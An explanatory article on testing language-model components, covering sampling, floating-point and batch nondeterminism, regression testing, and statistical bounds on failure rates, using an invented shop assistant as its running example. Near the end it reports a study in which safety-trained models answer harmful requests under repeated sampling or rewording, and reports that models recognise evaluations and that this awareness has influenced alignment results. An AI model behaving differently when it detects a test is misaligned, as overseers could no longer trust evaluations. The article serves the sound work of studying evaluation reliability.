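# Testing nondeterministic AI components: why fixing one failure can introduce undetected new ones

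## What makes a learned component harder to test than ordinary code?

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from training on data, rather than from rules written by a programmer as in ordinary code. Examples include spam filters, image classifiers and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one piece of it after another. Companies build these models into products that answer customers or summarise records, and their engineers have to test them before release and after every change.

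Most methods for testing learned components come from ordinary code. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that ordinary testing relies on the same input always giving the same output and on a clear way to tell a right output from a wrong one, and that learned components lack both. When changing ordinary code, engineers can also usually work out what else an edit will affect. They can do this only very roughly with a learned component, so a team that repairs one failure may cause another elsewhere and release it without noticing.

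### Tests, oracles and regression tests

*Chapter 4* of the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK), a reference guide, defines testing as checking that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of test cases, which the tester selects from a usually infinite range of possible executions. In the textbook *Software Testing*, a test case is associated with a program behaviour and has inputs and expected outputs. Suppose a shop's refund function returns the full price within 30 days of purchase and nothing afterwards. One test case might be a €40 order that is 12 days old, with an expected output of €40. The engineer executes the function on that input, which counts as one run, and compares the result with the expected output.

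The oracle is whatever makes the comparison. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle for the refund function is easy to build because the shop's rule is a specification, which states what counts as a correct output for every input the program accepts. Many programs lack a full specification, so the tester relies on partial checks. One is to look for crashes, which are nearly always wrong whatever the program is for. Another is to check a known relation between outputs. For example, an exponential function's outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either. This check will catch some errors and miss others. If no such check is available, a person looks at the output and decides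 whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They note that, in general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

A regression test is one that engineers rerun after a change to find out whether the change has broken something that worked. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* describes the practice as selective retesting to verify that the software about to be released will not have unintended effects. As Barr and colleagues point out, it rests on the rarely stated assumption that the previous version can serve as the oracle for everything it already did. This is reasonable for a bug fix, because the team wants all behaviour except the bug to stay the same, and the old expected outputs still apply.

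This is why regression tests work in ordinary software. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, and only the code has changed, then the change broke something, or occasionally the test itself was wrong. *Software Testing* calls a fix deficient when it makes formerly correct software misbehave. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) start from the convention that a single newly failing test indicates a bug, and argue that it does not hold for language models.

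### How ordinary code partly escapes the limits of testing

Testing has a well-known limit even for ordinary code. At a conference in Rome in October 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (NATO Science Committee, *Software Engineering Techniques*, 1970). He was concluding a narrower argument, though people often quote the remark as a general criticism of testing.

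In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that was designed to multiply two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs, can test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of convincingly demonstrating that the circuit was correct was not to treat it as a black box.

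The remark has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* mentions that trying every input proves a function correct if the set of inputs is finite, and that even with infinitely many inputs, a test rules out bugs for the inputs actually tested. The multiplier shows that the exception for finite sets is of little use when the set is large.

Reading a program's code can show much more than testing it from the outside. Dijkstra gives a two-line example with two numbers, *r* and *d*, where *r* starts out at least 0 and less than *d*. The program halves *d*, then subtracts *d* from *r* if *d* is no greater than *r*. Afterwards, *r* is still at least 0 and less than *d*. This is because halving *d* leaves *r* less than 2*d*. If *r* is also less than the new *d*, the program doesn't change it and the condition holds. Otherwise *r* is at least *d* but less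 than 2*d*, so subtracting *d* leaves it at least 0 and less than *d*. This short argument covers every pair of numbers that meets the starting condition, without anyone running the program.

Proofs of this kind can find errors that testing misses. At the Rome conference, Peter Lucas described a proof that had exposed an error in how a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) allocated storage. The compiler's developers and the product test had both missed it. Full proof is expensive, and most commercial software does without it, but Brucker notes in *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (2016) that some operating-system kernels have been fully verified.

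Engineers routinely use the structure of their code to choose tests, even if they never write a proof. The refund function contains one condition, whether the order is more than 30 days old. Anyone reading it can see that days 12 and 13 take the same path, so an engineer can learn about day 13 by testing day 12 and should focus on days 30 and 31. Alan Perlis took roughly this view in Rome, arguing against Dijkstra that a modest number of well-studied test cases would be enough and that the hard part was isolating the right ones. Tony Hoare thought testing should establish the starting points of an inductive proof that a program which works on certain data will work on any. Under either view, engineers need a reason to extend results from tested cases to untested ones, and with ordinary code they find that reason by reading the code.

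Dividing a program into modules also helps engineers look for trouble where an edit could have caused it. If the function that calculates postage shares no data with the refund function and never calls it, an edit to one cannot alter the other, and a colleague who reviews the edit can confirm this in a few minutes. Modules do not make large programs safe, however. Dijkstra observed that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole is correct with probability of something like *p<sup>N</sup>*, which is about 37% for a hundred components at 99% each.

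### The running example

The examples that follow use an invented online shop that built its customer-service assistant on a language model. The assistant answers questions about orders, deliveries and the shop's policies, and it can issue refunds. It handles 10,000 conversations a day. Before every release, its developers run a suite of 300 test cases, each consisting of a customer's message, some facts about the order and a way to judge the reply.

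Three hundred cases amount to 3% of one day's conversations. That share is small, but it matters more that the developers wrote the cases from their own idea of what customers ask. A component's operational profile is the actual mixture of inputs and conditions it meets in use. For the assistant, this includes how many messages concern late parcels, how many come from angry people or in a second language, and how these numbers change in the week after Christmas. The developers may not know how well their suite matches this profile. The difficulty is old. When someone in Rome asked Lucas how often obscure errors like the one in his compiler occurred in practice, he answered that nobody knew, and that "a compiler writer is not a prophet of all computer users."

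### Missing specification, opacity and nondeterminism

The shop can write down its refund policy, but not what counts as a correct reply to every message a customer might send. Two replies with no sentence in common may both be fine, and a reply that states the policy correctly may still be wrong for a customer who has just described a burnt hand. Real attempts to specify such tasks are similarly incomplete. Ma and colleagues had language models of 2022 and 2023 label online discussions as toxic or non-toxic, and their most detailed instructions explained that toxic comments can contain curse words, sound condescending or be mean to others. Because these are only possibilities, no reader could work out from them the right label for a given comment. Zhou, writing about assistants inside clinical software, counts the omission of a critical fact as an error if a competent expert would consider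 that fact necessary, which in effect makes the expert the oracle.

Learned components are also opaque. A language model or an image classifier consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. An engineer can read every weight but cannot find the place where refunds for damaged goods are decided, or look at a proposed change and list the conversations it will alter. No visible condition shows that day 12 and day 13 take the same path. The tester therefore has the same problem as the tester of Dijkstra's multiplier, but cannot solve it by examining the component's internal structure.

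The assistant is also nondeterministic, so sending the same message twice to what the developers believe is the same system can produce two different replies. Developers often want some variation, but Ma and colleagues note that it can appear even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next piece of text. A passing test of deterministic code proves that the program is right on the tested input, while a passing test of the assistant shows only that one run went well, so each test case may need many runs.

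People tend to treat nondeterminism, opacity and the lack of a specification as one problem, perhaps because language models have all three. Each can occur alone, and they call for different remedies. A program that rolls a simulated die ten times and adds up the results is nondeterministic but completely understood. Its author knows how likely every total is and can check the program by running it some thousands of times. An image classifier that always gives the same photograph the same label is repeatable, but that doesn't make its workings any easier to understand. Opacity can occur even where a perfect specification exists. If someone trained a neural network to multiply two 27-bit integers and ran it deterministically, one line would state what it should do and any calculator could check its answers, but the only way to establish that it was right on all 2<sup>54</sup> cases would be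 to try them. A specification can also be missing when the code is readable and deterministic. A hand-written program that picks which customer reviews to show first may have twenty readable rules and behave identically on every run, while nobody at the shop can say what the correct order would be.

An experiment with video models comes close to isolating the effect of opacity, because it had a clear oracle and deterministic executions. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned components on 506 pairs of videos. One video in each pair showed a physically possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object passing through a solid barrier, and the component had to pick the possible one. The researchers ran every pair under four settings, which varied the number of frames or the length of video the component received. Across both components,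 at least three of the four settings agreed in 875 test results. In 263 of these, or 30%, the remaining setting gave the opposite verdict. Another 126 results split two against two. Some of the disagreement doesn't indicate a fault in the component, as Huo and colleagues say, since a short sample of frames may miss the impossible moment. But they found out which pairs were sensitive to the setting by running all of them.

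Ordinary code can have all three properties too. SWEBOK warns that a complex ordinary system may react differently to the same input. Barr and colleagues remark that practitioners often write no specification at all, let alone a formal one. At the Rome conference, Roger Needham described systems so complex that the person fixing a bug does not understand much of the whole, and warned that an easy fix risks being "locally right but globally wrong." But with enough time and money, an engineer can usually reduce these problems in ordinary code by writing the specification, reading the modules involved, or finding the source of the variation and holding it constant. The assistant has all three properties at once, and at least the first two are inherent, since the shop chose a language model for a task whose rules nobody could write down.

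A failed regression test is harder to interpret when the component is learned. Suppose an assistant has been refunding orders more than 30 days old, so its developers add an instruction forbidding it. When they rerun the tests, a case that passed yesterday fails because a customer whose parcel arrived broken on day 12 now gets a link to a complaints form instead of a refund. In ordinary code, the change would be to blame. Here, the new instruction may be the cause, but the assistant may also have always sent one such customer in five to the form and passed yesterday by chance, or the form may be an acceptable answer that the test's writer did not think of. Ma and colleagues report that learned models commonly change individual answers after an update, which is why they think a single failing case does not mean what it would in ordinary software.

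Even if all 300 cases had passed, the developers would be little better off, because they can't explain why their new sentence would leave conversations outside the suite unaffected. The refund function's author, by contrast, can explain why an edit to the 30-day rule doesn't change the postage calculation. The assistant's developers also don't know which of the 300 cases the new sentence was likely to affect, so they can't sensibly choose a few to rerun.

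## Why does the same input give different outputs, and can that be switched off?

Suppose a customer sends the shop's assistant the same message twice, and gets a refund the first time and a link to the complaints form the second. This is most likely because the software running a language model normally picks its words partly by chance. Developers can turn that chance off, but replies can still differ because of how computers round numbers and how companies share machines among many users. The assistant may also have looked up the order and found that its status had changed.

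### Sampling and temperature

The pieces of text that a language model predicts are called tokens, and each is a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

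where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

Suppose the assistant has written "I can offer you a". The most likely next tokens are "refund", with a score of 2, and "replacement", with a score of 1. All other tokens score far lower. At a temperature of 1, "refund" has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 its probability is 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. At temperature zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. This is called greedy decoding.

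Developers don't always want greedy decoding, because some models do worse under it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run programs, on 500 software-repair tasks. In one set-up, an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. For another model, Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to zero made no detectable difference. Developers who do want greedy decoding usually have to change the temperature setting, because most providers' default is 1.0, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026). *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero at all.

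Sampling alone would not prevent anyone from repeating a conversation exactly, because the "random" draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a run with a fixed seed is reproducible in the way a computer simulation is, provided the model, input and numerical calculation also stay the same. In practice, the numerical calculation often changes between runs.

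### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, even though neither order is a mistake. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

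Real computers keep more digits than this, though sometimes only a few more. BF16, the format most often used to run language models, stores numbers to between two and three decimal digits, and the larger FP32 format stores them to about seven. Calculating a token's score involves many long sums, and this effect can occur in each of them.

### Other people's requests

Rounding produces variation only if something changes the order of addition, since adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same answer. A graphics processor (GPU) that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets identical results down to the last bit, and the operations a language model needs to produce text normally have this property too. A common explanation is that the order depends on which of the GPU's many parallel cores finishes first, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*,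 a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this is mostly wrong for language models. It quotes a passage from Yuan, Li and colleagues' *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) as an example of the mistake.

According to the article, the order of the additions changes with the number of requests on the server. Servers process requests in batches. When a batch is large, the fastest arrangement is for each core to calculate whole sums. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between cores and then adds up the partial results, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, so a customer's reply can depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes between customers. Exactly the same batch would produce the same outputs again, but a customer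 cannot see or control the rest of the batch.

A calculation is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the batch size. Most of the fast routines that run language models are not batch-invariant.

### How one token flips

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a language model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

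The two continuations presumably had almost equal scores. A different batch size changed the rounding, which shifted the scores slightly and put the other continuation ahead. Greedy decoding takes the top token however small its lead, so this small shift changed the word it chose. The model then calculated every later token from text containing that word. The 992 replies that mentioned Queens split at later points in the same way, and the most common complete text appeared only 78 times.

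Yuan and colleagues recorded the probabilities at one such split. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When the same model answered the same question again, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

For most tokens, the variation between runs is too small to change which one the model picks. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions through four models on four kinds of processor. They ran each configuration 50 times, with other questions in the same batch, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5%. But these figures include many tokens that had almost no chance of being picked. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 moved considerably,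 while those near 0 or 1 barely moved.

The softmax formula explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores fluctuated by similar amounts everywhere. With two candidate tokens at 50% each, raising one score by 0.1 takes its probability to 52.5%. For a token already at 99%, the same increase adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. So once the assistant has written the first half of the word "refund", rounding will hardly ever change the second half. Rounding can easily matter when the model is nearly undecided between offering a refund and sending a link, and a tester will care about many such choices. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how unstable a reply is from the token probabilities of a single run.

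Their models had at most 12 billion parameters and ran in BF16 on one processor each, so larger systems may behave differently. The effect of batch size is also unresolved. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues, who made a different comparison, saw more in smaller ones, so a team can't rely on either larger or smaller batches to make its results more consistent.

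### Hardware and precision

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change test scores. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated the runs in BF16, in FP16 (which also uses 16 bits but keeps slightly more digits) and in FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of scores across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

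| Model | Accuracy, percentage points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | Output length, tokens (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The 9-point figure looks worse than it is because the test had only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a larger set of problems, MATH500, no model's accuracy had a standard deviation above 1.6 points in any format. Yet the first DeepSeek model's texts diverged at some point on more than 90% of those problems in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Evidently most of the divergence in BF16 did not affect the overall score, either because the final answers agreed or because gains and losses cancelled out.

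The extra digits make ties less common but don't eliminate them, and FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting each to 32 bits just before use. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

### Changes outside the calculation

A company that rents its model has even less control. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers may replace a model with a new version without changing its name. They cite OpenAI, which warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time and offers an identifier that helps customers notice changes to the underlying system. Outputs can also change if the provider adds a sentence to its own hidden instructions. Customers can sometimes ask for a fixed version,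 which removes this cause of variation but none of the others.

Agents' outputs also vary because agents act on a world that keeps changing. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a refund agent, much like the shop's assistant, whose behavior depends on the order database, the time of day, the retrieved refund policy and the state of the support queue. Fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database row from changing. The remedy is to save the exact text given to the model and to replay recorded answers from the tools instead of calling them again. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* similarly uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any remaining differences must come from the model.

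An agent also turns small differences into large ones, since a single changed token may send it to a different file or tool, and the result then feeds into everything that follows. In the 60,000 coding runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and then followed different strategies. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, as the standard deviation was still between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and for one agent it rose from 0.7 to 1.2.

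### What it takes to switch it off

Engineers can fix the numerical part of the problem. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that sum long lists of numbers so that they add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

Deterministic software runs more slowly. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%, on a different workload, for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely available program for running language models. In 50 trials with prompts of varying length, ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one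 prompt, while deterministic mode always produced just one. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so replies can be exactly repeatable even at temperatures above zero.

Averages like these can understate the slowdown on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a deterministic reply. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, which cut the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids rewriting the routines by padding computations to control their dimensions. It reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods, so the slowdown is evidently still shrinking.

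A mode labelled deterministic may not be fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and the same state of the random-number generator always yield scores that match to the last bit. They varied the batch, how the server cuts long prompts into chunks, and its reuse of stored calculations when two prompts begin with the same text. On the model Llama3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups they tried, from SGLang and a similar program called vLLM, passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four showed mismatches under every kind of variation. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch in the scores need not be a bug for the intended use, and many mismatches would never change a word of the output.

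Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and it has a machine-checked proof that scheduling and stored calculations cannot alter the scores. Dijkstra wanted this kind of argument for his multiplier, and it is possible here because the software that schedules requests and adds up numbers is ordinary code with a clear specification. The proof does not cover the model's behaviour, and Qin and colleagues state that a system can satisfy their definition and still produce the wrong scores every time.

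### Whether determinism makes testing easier

Exact replay is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a refund in one of every 50 replies to a certain message. A developer who sends the message a dozen times to reproduce the failure has a 78% chance of not seeing it. With the original seed and input and a deterministic server, the failure reappears on the first try. The developer can then remove the retrieved policy document, run the case again and see whether the refusal disappears. Thinking Machines Lab also objects to a habit that nondeterminism encourages. Engineers who believe that their system is "probabilistic" anyway are tempted to loosen a failing test until it passes, and some of the failures they dismiss this way are real bugs.

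But determinism only guarantees the same output for an identical input, and customers don't write identical messages. One writes that her parcel arrived smashed, another that the box was crushed. If the assistant used to send one such customer in five to the complaints form by chance, a deterministic version might send everyone who says "crushed" there and nobody who says "smashed". Just as many customers could end up at the form, and a test that used "smashed" would pass every time.

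The coding agents' results can depend heavily on chance. With five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in one set-up but only 15.5% all five times, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than a third of the tasks. With a fixed seed, each of those tasks would count as either a pass or a failure, but the agent would be no better at solving them.

Joshi and colleagues take this objection furthest, arguing that "deterministic inference kills". They say that a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, so testing one reply per prompt hides both the model's uncertainty and its rare dangerous outputs. They gave 17 models four standard language tasks, in the original wording and in reworded versions with the same correct answers, and divided accuracy on the reworded versions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, the ratio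 was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding, and between 0.85 and 0.91 when they sampled ten answers and took the most common one.

This is decent evidence that one greedy answer is a poor guide to how a model handles rewording. It is weaker evidence against determinism, because the experiment compares a single answer with a vote among ten, and voting may well help by itself. It also conflates varied replies with unrepeatable ones, which seeded sampling separates. A team with a deterministic server can sample ten replies with ten different seeds, see the same spread that Joshi and colleagues want to see, and still replay any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues concede much of this, calling deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing, but they oppose making bit-for-bit identity the normal goal for released systems. They would rather have a stable distribution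 of replies, or replies that keep the same meaning when their wording varies. A shop that wants every customer with a broken parcel to get a refund needs the second.

Their warning about rare outputs applies most directly when the test and the product use different settings. A team that tests at temperature zero and releases at temperature 1 is in effect testing a different system, and the 11-point gap for DeepSWE-preview shows how different it can be. If the shop rents its model, it probably can't choose a deterministic server, since a seed usually can't remove numerical variation in a service that someone else runs, as Hydari and Iqbal note. Its developers can still save each conversation's full input and tool results, and run every test case several times at the temperature customers will get, with more runs if they need to catch rarer failures.

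## How much can a given number of tests establish?

If all 300 of the shop's test cases pass, its developers can calculate how high the assistant's failure rate might still be. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen real customer conversation ends in an unacceptable reply. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the failure rate were 2%, all 300 tests would pass only 0.2% of the time, so the developers can reasonably rule out a rate that high, but they can't rule out 0.5%, because all 300 would then pass 22% of the time.

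Testers usually use a 5% cutoff. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent runs can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For the shop's 300 cases the bound is 1%, which allows up to about 100 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to establish that. If one of the 300 had failed, the bound would be about 1.6%.

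For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The first three columns below follow the tables in Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), and the last column applies each rate to the shop.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Failures at that rate, with 10,000 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 100 a day |
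| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 a day |

### Repeating one test case

The same formula applies to a single test case run many times, where *p* is now the failure rate on that message. Suppose the assistant mishandles a question about a broken parcel in 5% of runs. A single run misses the defect 95% of the time, and ten runs all miss it about 60% of the time, since 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.6. The developers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running every case in the suite 59 times would take nearly 18,000 runs.

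A single run often misses failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse such requests. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had rates of 1.6% and 63.9%, so the two models differed only in the repeated test. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest rates of the five models on both tests, at 0.3% and 17.9%.

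### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this arithmetic decades ago. Their programs were mostly deterministic, but the engineers still needed probabilities. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains that a faulty program may fail every time on a certain input, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10<sup>−9</sup> during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the system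 meets the limit would take about three times as long, with no failures. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

Engineers had hoped to get around this by using debugging history. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions of a program, each with one more bug removed, and extends it to predict the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures suggested that the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs had been removed. But the program would by then fail so rarely that finding the 23rd bug would take about 10<sup>14</sup> test inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.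 For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

So the method fails even if the curve is exactly right. Littlewood expects diminishing returns from debugging in general because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. Each later fault therefore takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

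Littlewood also reports a result he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and there is no other evidence, a tester can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run that long again without failing. The same holds for counts of runs. If the tester initially considers every failure rate equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that *m* further runs will be clean after *n* clean ones, which is about one half when *m* equals *n*. After 300 clean tests, the shop has even odds of getting through its next 300 conversations without a failure, and it handles that many in 43 minutes at 10,000 a day.

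Testing can still establish more modest reliability. Engineers required the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and Littlewood says they ran a test large enough to establish a rate ten times lower. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that even a rough figure is useful. He imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with probability 10<sup>−5</sup> and the backup with probability 10<sup>−2</sup>. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will work on improving C. But if they can justify only a figure of 10<sup>−2</sup> for the program, the program and backup both fail with probability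 10<sup>−4</sup>, so the engineers should improve that pair first.

Ashmore's test environment ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would take about eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests without a failure needed to show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is at most one in a million. But his oracle was a formal specification that a computer could execute, and the shop has no such specification for a good reply. If a person needs one minute to judge each reply, judging 30,000 replies takes 500 hours, so generating enough replies is much easier for the shop than judging them.

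### When the runs are not independent or the oracle is wrong

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, the oracle is correct, the tests come from the operational profile and the system stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guide partly because developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records tended to overlook such conditions.

Runs are not independent if they share a cause of failure. Suppose the developers write 30 messages and run each ten times. If every message either always passes or always fails, the 300 runs give no more information than 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. Stored information can also link runs. Ladkin and Littlewood require a program to start each run from the same state, or to behave as if it did. They note that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to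 seed its random-number generator with the leftover data, so one run can affect the next. Similarly, if an assistant keeps notes on its customers, a conversation in March may fail because of a note from January.

The oracle has to catch every failure. If reviewers notice only 60% of unacceptable replies, they observe a failure rate of 0.6*p*, and 300 apparently clean runs bound the true rate at about 1.7%. This correction assumes that they miss failures at random. If they all wrongly believe that the shop's refund period is 60 days, they won't notice when the assistant makes the same mistake, however many runs they review.

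More runs also make a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 good replies to the same message. Angell and colleagues used a language model as their judge, and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Llama's 74.0% may therefore include some requests that never produced a harmful reply.

### Tests that differ from real use

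The bound applies only to the population from which the tester drew the cases. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. They give the example of a program that stops doing its normal job when a special combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The operating records contain no such combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the program will fail repeatedly, even though it has no recorded failures. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

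A small change in the wording of a request can change how often a language model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways that were not meant as tricks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in 8 million replies. For the rewording with the highest estimate, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the figure was 28%. That is the worst of 25 rewordings, and estimates as low as one in 8 million are hard to check, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were not unusual. Passing tests on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to another.

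Language models can also recognise many tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation, labelled almost all the examples from traditional test sets as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and OpenAI has stated elsewhere that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the 3/*n* bound applies only to its behaviour during testing.

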